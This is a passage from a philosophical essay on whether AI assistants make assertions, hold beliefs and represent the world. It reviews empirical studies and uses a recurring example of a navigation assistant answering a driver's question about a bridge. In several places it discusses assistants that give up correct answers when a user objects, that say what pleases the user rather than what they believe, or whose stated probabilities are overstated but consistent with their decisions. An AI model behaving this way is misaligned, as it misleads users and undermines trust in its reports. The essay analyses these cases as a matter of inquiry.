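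Some views fall between saying that chatbots make assertions and saying that they don't. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose that chatbots make proto-assertions, roughly as children do at an early stage of learning to talk. Sambrotta objects that such children are already partly sensitive to the norms of inference, whereas models respond to norms of a different kind. Sambrotta has more sympathy for Mallory's suggestion that users engage in make-believe, treating the outputs as if a responsible agent had asserted them, and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts". Still, a system does seem able to have some of the abilities that go into assertion without having others. A tuned assistant may describe the bridge, answer a challenge and take back a claim, yet have nothing to lose if the claim is false. It is more informative to call this a borderline case of assertion than to simply accept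 or reject it as assertion.

Other writers are more open to applying inferentialism to language models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explore Brandom's semantics as a framework for understanding these models, and look for features it shares with the Transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A good match would help explain how a model's words relate to one another, but the driver still wouldn't know who is responsible for what the model says.

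### What models grasp about other people's assertions

A system that grasps the norms of assertion should be able to apply them to other speakers, and researchers can test whether it does. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, use a puzzle the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it, and here she goes on to deny believing it. If she were only reading the words aloud, she wouldn't represent herself as believing anything, and the absurdity would disappear.

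The experiment covered 12 models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first. The test sentences used 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". For each proposition p, a speaker called Robin says either "p, but I don't believe that" (the Moorean sentence), "p, but that's okay" (harmless) or "p, but it isn't" (contradictory), and the model judges whether what she says makes sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often, as people do. The only exception was Haiku with reasoning. Rewording the Moorean sentence did not raise the acceptance rate for any family, although a few individual models accepted some paraphrases more often than the original.

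The researchers then kept the words the same and changed the situation. Robin's teacher asks her to read aloud the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment of her own. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." As a control, the researchers also had her say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which begins with a claim that isn't on the worksheet. The numbers below are average changes in acceptance, in percentage points, from the ordinary case in which she asserts the sentence.

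| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence that begins with the worksheet's words | +53 | +40 |
| The harmless sentence | +6 | +15 |
| The Moorean sentence that begins with her own claim | −4 | +10 |

So most of the models respond to whether Robin is asserting or reading. This is hard to explain if they are only responding to which strings of words sound bad, because the string stayed the same.

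But they might be recalling a textbook rule about such sentences without thinking about Robin's position at all. To find out, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a model of communication in which a listener works out a speaker's situation by asking when such a speaker would have said those words:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S_1(u \mid s)$$

Here $S_1(u \mid s)$ is how likely a speaker in situation $s$ is to say $u$, $P(s)$ is how likely that situation was beforehand, and $L_1(s \mid u)$ is how likely the listener thinks it is after hearing $u$. They described 12 situations to each model. In separate prompts, they asked it to rate what Robin would say in each situation and which situations she might be in when she says each sentence. If a model reasons about speakers this way, its two sets of answers should agree.

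Most models gave answers as speaker and listener that didn't match. In one situation, Robin has evidence that something is so but still believes it isn't. For example, she might have read an engineers' report showing that a glass skywalk is safe and still believe it is unsafe. Most models had Robin say that it isn't safe, which fits the norm "assert only what you believe", and ruled out the Moorean sentence "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when asked which situations could lead Robin to say that sentence, these models included this one. Such mistakes were more common when the models reasoned first. Of the situations in which a model as speaker would never use the Moorean sentence, the same model as listener still accepted between 2% and 34% without reasoning and between 27% and 58% with it, depending on the model family. Only three models without reasoning, and one with it, gave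 matching answers throughout.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The written reasoning of the Qwen models and Haiku supports this, since over 89% of it mentions Moore by name, though the researchers warn that such text may not reflect what produced the answer. They also note that larger proprietary models may behave differently. Testing people on the same 12 situations would help, because many competent speakers would probably contradict themselves too. Someone can also be bound by the rules of baseball without being able to apply them consistently to imaginary players. The models were asked to judge what Robin may say, so the study gives no direct evidence about whether a model's own claims commit it to anything.

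Chatbots sometimes say things that are close to Moorean sentences. If an assistant says "The bridge is open, though as an AI I have no beliefs", its statement entails that it doesn't believe the bridge is open. Few drivers would find this absurd. They may hear the second half as a routine disclaimer, or they may use the answer without supposing that anyone has vouched for it, which treats the assistant more like Almotahari's clock than like a dispatcher.

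### Whether the assistant keeps to its answer

The driver can also test the assistant by challenging one of its own claims. It can respond by giving grounds, deferring to someone else or withdrawing the claim. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable propositions, so the driver needs to check more than whether the assistant is talking about the right bridge.

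The option to withdraw a claim makes testing harder. Suppose the driver says, "Are you sure? I heard it was shut," and the assistant apologises and says that the bridge is closed. It hasn't broken any rule, since speakers may withdraw their claims. But if it withdraws every claim as soon as someone objects, nobody can hold it to any of them. A dispatcher who behaved like this would soon lose his colleagues' trust, so he has a reason to stand by what he says. The assistant has no such reason if Butlin and Viebahn are right about sanctions. Its training on human rankings may also have favoured agreement with the user.

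A useful test therefore has to distinguish giving way for a good reason from giving way without one. The tester could start with questions whose answers she knows, then respond to each reply with a bare "Are you sure?", a flat denial, a bad argument, or real new evidence such as an updated notice. A speaker who takes commitments seriously would give up a correct answer only for the new evidence. The tester also needs to include wrong answers, because otherwise an assistant that never backed down would get a perfect score. She needs to ask some questions twice without a challenge too. A model's wording is usually partly random, so some answers will change anyway, and she shouldn't count those changes as giving way.

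She should also look at the assistant's reasons, since it can keep saying "open" without ever showing that it is entitled to the claim. But it doesn't have to justify itself every time it is challenged. Brandom (2018) holds that a speaker's entitlement to a claim is always potentially at issue, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a challenge can be inappropriate if the conversation has already settled the matter. After the assistant has quoted a current notice, a tenth "Are you sure?" doesn't call for a new answer. If it then switches to "closed", the driver has learned that repeating the question can change its answer about the bridge.

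Good results on such a test would not persuade Fenoglio, who thinks no behaviour can establish a commitment. Bad results would matter on any of these views, because an assistant that abandons correct answers at the first objection has no stable position to be held to. From bad results alone, the driver still couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed its mind or merely stopped disagreeing with her. To find out, she would need evidence about what the model represented after it backed down.

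## Inferring beliefs from behaviour

An interpretationist would first look at what else the assistant does. Suppose it has backed down and told the driver that the bridge is closed, and she then asks for a route and an arrival time. If it still sends her over the bridge, the belief that the bridge is open predicts its behaviour better than the belief that it is closed. If the route and the arrival time both allow for a detour, the assistant has changed its mind. For an interpretationist, there is nothing more to learn about what the assistant believes once we know which belief best predicts its behaviour.

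Interpretationists fall between the social-normative and representational accounts. Like Brandom, they rely on norms of rationality, because an interpreter works out what the assistant believes partly by asking what it ought to believe given its evidence. But they claim that the pattern they find in its behaviour exists whether or not anyone notices it. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) reports that Dennett called this position mild realism, to distinguish it from the strong realism of philosophers who identify beliefs with internal states.

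### Radical interpretation and the intentional stance

Davidson set out a project he called radical interpretation in 1973. The interpreter starts without knowing what a speaker believes, wants or means, and has to work all of it out from behaviour. The trouble is that beliefs and meanings depend on each other. Suppose an interpreter who knows no German hears a dispatcher say "Offen" while looking at a raised barrier. The word might mean "open". It might also mean "closed", with the dispatcher mistaken about the barrier. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity: the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, as far as she can judge, wherever that is plausible. She can then work out what the words mean from the circumstances in which the speaker accepts them, and use those meanings to identify the occasional mistake. (Charity therefore limits how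 much error an interpreter can find.)

Lewis replied in 1974 with a version that allows more evidence. Chalmers explains that Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl, including those about his brain, and has to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Lewis conceded that nobody could do this with a real person. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for an AI system, since researchers can know nearly everything about the computation it performs. Davidson's interpreter would have to treat two AI systems alike if they behaved alike, whereas Lewis's could distinguish them by their internal workings.

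Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which Frankish contrasts with two other ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics, which is hopeless for a network with billions of weights. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, we attribute to the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its information and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on them. For example, suppose the assistant, whose purpose is to help drivers, has received a notice that the bridge is open. We attribute to it the belief that the bridge is open and the desire to save the driver time, and predict that it will choose a route over the bridge.

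Frankish tried this informally on ChatGPT 3.5. It told him that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it answered that he was in Berdychiv, not Rome. From the design stance, we can predict only that a chatbot will reply appropriately. To predict the particular reply, we have to treat the question as a question and the system as having a view about the answer. Even so, Frankish thinks language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action.

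Many people find such predictions useful but don't want to say that a chatbot literally believes anything. For them, Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if, on a suitable scheme of interpretation, we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes p. Interpretationists give the same condition for belief. The difference is that they offer it as a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers merely stipulates what he means by a new word. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can therefore accept that the assistant has a quasi-belief about the bridge. (Chalmers has his own view about which entity has it, tied to the conversation.)

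DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs are hollow. An AI system might have rich computational states unlike anything in human psychology, and someone who attributed quasi-beliefs to it could miss them. That is true, but Chalmers introduced the term to set aside questions about what lies behind the behaviour. Attributing quasi-beliefs to a navigation assistant is enough for a driver who wants to know which route it will suggest next, but it doesn't explain what in the machine produces the suggestion.

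### New names for new things

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having views of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a position they call bibliotechnism, which holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their output comes from human text. Similarly, a photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author did.

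Models constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnists can explain why these sentences have meaning. The individual words inherit their meanings from the training text. The sentence as a whole is meaningful because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A program that picks words at random has no such sensitivity, so if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the output would be meaningless, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

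New names are harder to explain than names already used in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though no training text uses it for him. In their second case, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to those parts earlier, because the picture didn't exist. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. If models have intentions, the theory covers both cases as it stands.

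Bibliotechnists could look for the intention in a person instead, and Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training wanted it to communicate. But models without this training can probably do the task too.
- The developers may have intended the output to be meaningful, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But one team might build a model only to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's names referred to anything.
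- The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But the same prompt could come from a program that generates prompts at random.
- Readers may give the name its meaning by learning something from it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but it seems to let in too much. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, yet the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

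A bibliotechnist can also deny that the new names mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to this view, though it requires saying that apparently meaningful text is meaningless.

They dismiss the role of the user's intention too quickly. In ordinary conversations, the user has asked for a name and knows what it is for. Their reply depends on the judgement that the name would still refer to Robespierre if the prompt were random, and someone who doesn't already credit the model with intentions may not share that judgement. The description of Marion Starlight also fits Saint-Just fairly well, since he sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. If the model intended one of them, it should keep giving that man's year of birth in later answers, 1758 for Robespierre or 1767 for Saint-Just, however the question is worded. If it switched between them,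 there would be little reason to attribute an intention at all.

Lederman and Mahowald accept that consistency matters. If a model makes up the claim that a professor named Lu teaches at Harvard, it may still be useful to attribute that belief to the model, because we can then predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would stop being useful, and if its answers about everything were as inconsistent, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

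### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers about that case. They call the number z and interpret it as the model's credence, or degree of belief.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile and has to judge whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result. For each case, the researchers put 16 separate prompts to the model:

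| Type of prompt | Number | Example from the medical domain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Choice from five options | 2 | From "very unlikely" to "very likely", or from five ranges of probability |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
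| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as a needless screening |

The last three examples are the same problem in different words. Someone who only cares about the average outcome should accept a bet that wins r points or loses 1 whenever the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is 20% if r is 4.

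If the relation between z and the answers could take any form, one number could encode any behaviour, so Smolin and Wilder required the chance of a "yes" to rise steadily with z. They also fixed the scale by assuming that a model's stated probability equals z on average. They fitted the details on some cases and made predictions for others, first inferring z from the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferring z from the decisions to predict the probability answers.

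The study tested nine models. For the most capable, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is roughly how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model's actual answers differed, so guessing would score 0.5. Less capable models did much worse. Giving each case two numbers instead of one, or allowing more complicated curves, improved the predictions very little. For the best models, predictions from the stated probability alone beat chance by over 90% as much as predictions from all the other answers together. So stated probabilities are good measurements of z, at least in strong models.

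A harder test was to predict answers to a type of prompt that the researchers hadn't used in fitting. For this they used one formula for thresholds, bets and costs:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)]$$

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt states or implies, and logit(x) is the log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). α is a general bias towards acting or not acting, and β is how sharply the model switches between the two as z crosses the threshold.

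To apply this to the bridge, let z = 0.7 be the assistant's degree of belief that the bridge is open, and let acting be recommending the route over it. Take α = 0 and β = 2 as illustrative values. If the detour is very long, the driver might tell the assistant to recommend the bridge if the probability that it is open is at least one third. The logit of 0.7 is about 0.85 and the logit of one third is about −0.69, a difference of 1.54. Doubling this gives 3.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.96. If being turned back would be costly, she might set the threshold at 0.8. Its logit is about 1.39, so the difference is −0.54, and the chance that the assistant recommends the bridge falls to about 0.25. A perfectly consistent assistant would never recommend it at that threshold. (Smolin and Wilder only tested thresholds between 5% and 33.3%, so the second result goes beyond their data.)

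Smolin and Wilder could use this formula to predict the strongest models' answers to an unfamiliar type of prompt, in an unfamiliar domain, or both, but the predictions for weaker models got noticeably worse. The wording also affected weaker models' answers. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening, an effect largely absent in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. Refusing a single favourable bet is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a belief.

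The researchers also tested how beliefs shift during reasoning, using DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B. Each model wrote five pieces of reasoning about a case, and after each piece the researchers asked it five times for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had written. In a second experiment, answers that followed one piece of reasoning predicted answers after a different piece to some extent, but they usually predicted other answers after the same piece better. If the driver asks about the bridge in two fresh chats and gets different probabilities, the assistant may have reasoned its way to a different view each time.

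### Systems that pass too easily

DeVita thinks interpretationists attribute too much to systems such as robot vacuum cleaners and the chess computer Deep Blue. We can explain a vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but DeVita denies that this explanation matches reality. DeVita would describe AI systems in neutral terms, as taking a query, consulting a body of information and producing an output with a certainty between 0 and 1. But someone would still have to measure that certainty, probably by a method much like Smolin and Wilder's. The new vocabulary would seem to add little beyond a warning against assuming that the machine is like us.

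Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs widely, within limits. Frankish explains that we should take the intentional stance only if it gives predictions that we couldn't feasibly get otherwise, and should attribute content no more detailed than those predictions need. A thermostat can't tell rooms from anything else, so it doesn't believe that the room is too hot. At most it believes that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property.

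Smolin and Wilder's test needs these limits too. Someone could write a short program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and medical history and derives all 16 answers from the result. One number would predict its answers almost perfectly. Dennett could reply that we don't need the intentional stance here, because we can do the same calculation ourselves. That reply makes belief depend partly on what else we can use for prediction. If researchers found an equally simple formula for a language model, the model would apparently stop having beliefs, though nothing about it had changed. Lederman and Mahowald expect that explanations of a model's inner workings will stay too complicated for this to happen, much as neuroscience hasn't replaced talk of what people want. They may be right, but it would be surprising if whether a machine has beliefs depended on how complicated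 those explanations are.

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, fooled some of its users with stock replies. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. They treat ELIZA as a lookup table, and say that this explains its behaviour better than beliefs do because it also predicts ELIZA's mistakes. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a gigantic table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. Unlike ELIZA, Block's table makes no revealing mistakes. Attributing beliefs to it would meet all three criteria, since this would predict its replies accurately, over a wide range of circumstances, and far more easily than searching the table would. Yet most people feel that a machine that only looks up replies believes nothing.

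Nobody could build this table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible exchanges of 100 tokens, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. So a real system that talks sensibly about almost anything must use a more compact method than looking up whole conversations. This makes the table less of a worry in practice, but the objection was about what belief is. If the table would have no beliefs, behaviour alone isn't enough for belief. An interpretationist can accept that the table would believe things, or follow Lewis and let facts about the mechanism count. The second option moves interpretationism towards the representational account.

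In *And How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, not on deep cognitive or neural architecture. He thinks this view fits our intuitions and practical purposes better. Someone using an AI assistant wants to know what to expect from it, and its internal structure matters to her only if it affects that. Judged by behaviour, he says, robots and language models may soon have beliefs, and perhaps already do. The question is more complicated if belief also requires consciousness. A lookup table that gives the same answers as the assistant might then lack beliefs because it lacks experience, but so might the assistant, and no set of prompts would settle whether it does.

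### Whether the assistant wants anything

An interpreter can't attribute beliefs without also attributing desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. If the assistant has no desires, its belief about the bridge can't help it satisfy any.

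Most chatbots only produce text, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this rules out beliefs and desires, since a person who only ever sent messages could still have them. They also point to coding agents, models that use tools to carry out long programming tasks. Such an agent breaks a job into steps, runs tests and revises its plan when something fails, and it seems natural to say that it wants to finish the program and believes that a certain file contains the error. But they have doubts about this case too, because the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and instructions from developers and users may pull the agent's behaviour in different directions. The point about memory applies less well to assistants that save notes between sessions, and human employees also pursue goals that someone else has set.

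Goldstein and Levinstein take instability to be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to models. If a slight change in wording leads a model to behave quite differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to one goal. One response is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess wants to win, while another writing a poem has no interest in chess. Another response is that the model may have one stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user. Its changing answers would then show that it says things it doesn't believe, not that it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence as inconclusive and call for more research on how stable models are when prompts vary.

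Smolin and Wilder's study is research of this kind, and its results count against the strongest claims of instability, at least for capable models. But its prompts all ask directly about the same unknown fact and either state the aim or make it obvious, so the study gives little evidence about what a model pursues when nobody has told it what to aim for. It also doesn't test the effect of repeated challenges, such as a driver who keeps asking, "Are you sure?" Adding such a challenge before each of the 16 prompts would extend the study. If all the answers moved together, the challenge would have changed z, but if the model agreed with the challenger and kept making the old decisions, the challenge would have changed only what the model said.

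### When several interpretations fit

Beliefs and desires explain behaviour together, so different combinations of them can often explain the same behaviour. Suppose the driver objects and the assistant then says that the bridge is closed. It may believe this and want to inform her, or it may believe that the bridge is open and want to please her. Further questions help only if the two interpretations predict different answers, and an assistant determined to please her might also give a route and arrival time consistent with the bridge being closed.

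Smolin and Wilder's formula has the same problem in numerical form. An assistant with z = 0.7, α = 0 and β = 2 would act exactly as often, at every threshold, as one with z = 0.5, α ≈ 1.7 and β = 2. The first has no bias and is fairly confident that the bridge is open, while the second is undecided but inclined to recommend the bridge anyway. Decisions alone can't distinguish them, because adding a constant to every logit(z) and subtracting β times that constant from α leaves every prediction the same. Smolin and Wilder avoid this by tying z to the probabilities that the model states, which is reasonable if those statements are sincere. If a model overstated every probability and made its decisions fit, the method would produce a z that matched the overstatement. Their finding that stated probabilities measure z well therefore shows that a model's stated probabilities fit its decisions, but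 not that the model is honest.

Interpretationists needn't find all of this worrying. Frankish allows for several models of belief, suited to different purposes, which may pick out slightly different but equally real patterns. One interpreter might require a believer to act on a proposition, and another might also require it to say so, much as two people can disagree about whether a friend who avoids a safe bridge believes it's safe. This works when the patterns are compatible, but it doesn't help the driver decide whether the assistant thinks the bridge is closed or is only humouring her, since at most one of those descriptions is right.

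A strict interpretationist can say that if no possible behaviour would separate the two descriptions, there is no fact about which is right. This seems hard to accept, because one assistant might have stored the information that the bridge is open and used it to decide what to hide, while the other stored no such information. Chalmers notes that theories based only on how a system uses its states often leave such cases indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with the information that a state carries. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have an easier time with language models, since researchers have far better access to a model's activations than to a person's brain.

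## Deciding whether an internal state represents a proposition

A researcher can have access to a model's activations and still not know what, if anything, they represent. Suppose a pattern appears whenever the assistant has read a notice saying that the bridge is open. The pattern might represent the bridge, the notice, or nothing. We can also ask what the assistant's words represent, but the answer may be different. A printed timetable has content but no beliefs, and an animal that can't speak may have states that represent its surroundings.

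### What gives the assistant's words a content

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words get their meaning from speakers' intentions and that language models lack intentions of the right kind. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" means here. They extend the point to words in general because a speaker's intention also determines which community's conventions apply. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean the back of a car in Britain. Sita has the required intention if she has a concept of the animal and a thought containing this concept explains why she said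 "bat", even if she didn't consciously plan what to mean.

They think models lack even this, because a model assigns the token "bat" the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket, and because training only improves the model's predictions about tokens. The first reason is weak because it holds only for a token's initial list, which the network's layers then revise to fit the context.

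Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, which supposes a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, training on them would produce the same weights and outputs, so the model isn't sensitive to what the texts mean. But externalists, who hold that content depends partly on things outside the system, can accept the thought experiment. In a standard case that Cappelen and Dever (2021) give in *Making AI Intelligible*, someone who lives surrounded by water has beliefs about water, while an internally identical person surrounded by a different clear liquid has beliefs about that liquid. Likewise, two models could be internally identical and mean different things.

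Cappelen and Dever build on Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, others pick up the name, and a stranger far down the chain can refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about him. Kripke also required each new user to intend to use the name as the previous one did. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has no such intention, so isn't talking about the emperor. An AI system may also lack this intention. Cappelen and Dever reply that philosophers designed these theories around human beings and should look for a more general pattern that includes the human case.

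Cappelen and Dever use the example of SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses loan applicants. Programmers label past applicants "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training ties the output "high risk" to the property of being high risk, much as naming a baby ties the name to the baby. They admit that many details are unsettled. For example, if a programmer wrongly labels applicants A, B and C "high risk", training might tie the output to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of those three people. They would choose the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge. The content of an output could then depend on what a bank does with it, which is easier to accept for a credit score than for an English sentence.

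Cappelen and Dever also suggest that a system can refer to the dominant source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a famous boxer is the dominant source for "Muhammad", the system would refer to the boxer when it told some other Muhammad his credit score. The bridge example raises the same problem, since the training text may contain far more about a different Harbour Road Bridge in a larger town. An externalist could answer that the assistant took the name from tonight's notice and the driver's question, and that this chain leads to the local bridge. Cappelen and Dever's formulation would then need to change, because it mentions only training.

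On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the driver gives the answer an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as she might with a sentence an ant accidentally traced in the sand. But the ant's trail has no connection with English, whereas the assistant writes "open" because English speakers use that word for bridges that traffic can cross. The externalist account therefore seems more plausible for ordinary words. That account doesn't show that the assistant believes what it writes, because the sentences in a phrase book also have their usual English meanings.

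### Four theories of what a state represents

Philosophers developed their theories of representation mainly for brains. Goldstein and Levinstein apply informational, causal, structural and teleological theories to language models and argue that the models satisfy key conditions of each.

On informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it. One common definition is that a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if it makes $p$ more probable:

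$$\Pr(p \mid s) > \Pr(p)$$

If the bridge is open on 60% of all nights, but on 95% of the nights when the pattern appears in the assistant, then the pattern carries information about the bridge. Dretske set a higher standard. He required that, under suitable background conditions, the probability that the bridge is open given the pattern be 1.

Carrying information is common, and an account of representation based on it has trouble explaining error. The pattern appears when the bridge is open and also when the bridge is closed but the notice is out of date, so it correlates better with "open, or closed with an out-of-date notice" than with "open". If a state represented whatever it correlated with best, the assistant's state could never be wrong about the bridge, even on nights when the notice was out of date. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. To solve it, Dretske proposed that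 the information a state carries during a learning period determines what it represents afterwards. This is hard to apply to neural networks because their training data may already contain errors, like the mislabelled loan applicants.

Causal theorists hold that a state represents whatever causes it in the right way. Fodor's example is a cleverly painted mule that makes someone think of a zebra. The mule causes this thought only because zebras do, while zebras would cause it even if painted mules didn't. Fodor therefore holds that the thought is about zebras.

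Fodor's test may pick out the wrong thing in the bridge case. If the traffic authority began posting notices at random, the pattern would still follow the notices. If the assistant stopped responding to notices, the pattern would no longer follow the bridge. The connection with the bridge therefore depends on the connection with the notice, so the test suggests that the pattern represents the notice rather than the bridge. One reply is that a radio transcript or another driver's message could also produce the pattern, so it doesn't depend on any one kind of text.

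Timing is also a problem, because the bridge being open tonight can't have caused a notice that went up this morning. Goldstein and Levinstein borrow a comparison from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A barometer reading represents the coming storm, though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, the authority's decision to open the bridge causes both the notice and tonight's traffic.

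Structural theories require relations among internal states to mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who read the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text. In the bridge case, the assistant would need internal states that mirror how the local roads connect, and the notice would remove one connection from that structure.

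Structure alone doesn't settle what a state represents, because many things share the same structure. States that mirror a road network with five bridges also mirror a system of water pipes with five valves. A single state for "open" has almost no structure, so it could stand for anything with two settings. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reviews two further objections from the philosophy of science: an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city, and a city resembles its map but doesn't represent it. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure must be combined with another condition to fix content.

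Teleological theorists, such as Millikan, hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which usually means whatever explains why natural selection favoured it. A state can fail to perform its function, so these theories allow for misrepresentation. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects and that helped their ancestors catch flies. A toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but has seen correctly if it represents small, dark, moving things, as Karen Neander holds. Since most of the small, dark, moving objects where toads evolved were flies, it is hard to see how evolutionary history alone could decide between these descriptions.

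Goldstein and Levinstein think training is enough like natural selection to give a model's states functions, because training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Mutations are random and changes to weights are not, but they argue that this difference doesn't matter. The toad's problem remains, because the assistant's pattern might have the function of appearing when a bridge is open or of appearing when a text implies that one is. In accurate training texts, these two conditions occur together.

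### Whether training on text leads a model to track the world

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together. Ruyant similarly argues that when a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for the English word, not for a kind of astronomical object. On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by selecting data and fine-tuning. One reason Ruyant gives is that many tokens are fragments of words, and a fragment doesn't stand for part of what the word stands for. But the letters in a printed sentence don't stand for parts of Venus either, and the sentence is still about Venus. Ruyant's account also concerns what the whole model represents to its users, as a map does, so a state inside the model could have a different content.

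Model training gives some support to the text-only view. In the first stage of training, a model reduces its error by predicting the falsehoods that many writers repeat. Later training can reverse this if human raters mark those falsehoods down, but they can only do so when they recognise them. A state shaped by ratings might therefore have the function of tracking what raters accept.

A language model might still track the world as a means of predicting text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare this to evolution, which favoured reproductive success rather than true belief. People still track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce.

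A small calculation shows how truth-tracking could help with prediction. Imagine that a model is reading a log of lorries arriving at the bridge, in which each entry is either "crossed" or "turned back", and the bridge stays either open or closed all night. When it is open, 90% of entries are "crossed" (a few drivers change their minds). When it is closed, 5% are "crossed" by mistake. If the probability that the bridge is open starts at 0.7, the probability that the next entry is "crossed" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. Suppose the entry turns out to be "turned back". By Bayes' rule,

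$$\Pr(\text{open} \mid \text{turned back}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.20$$

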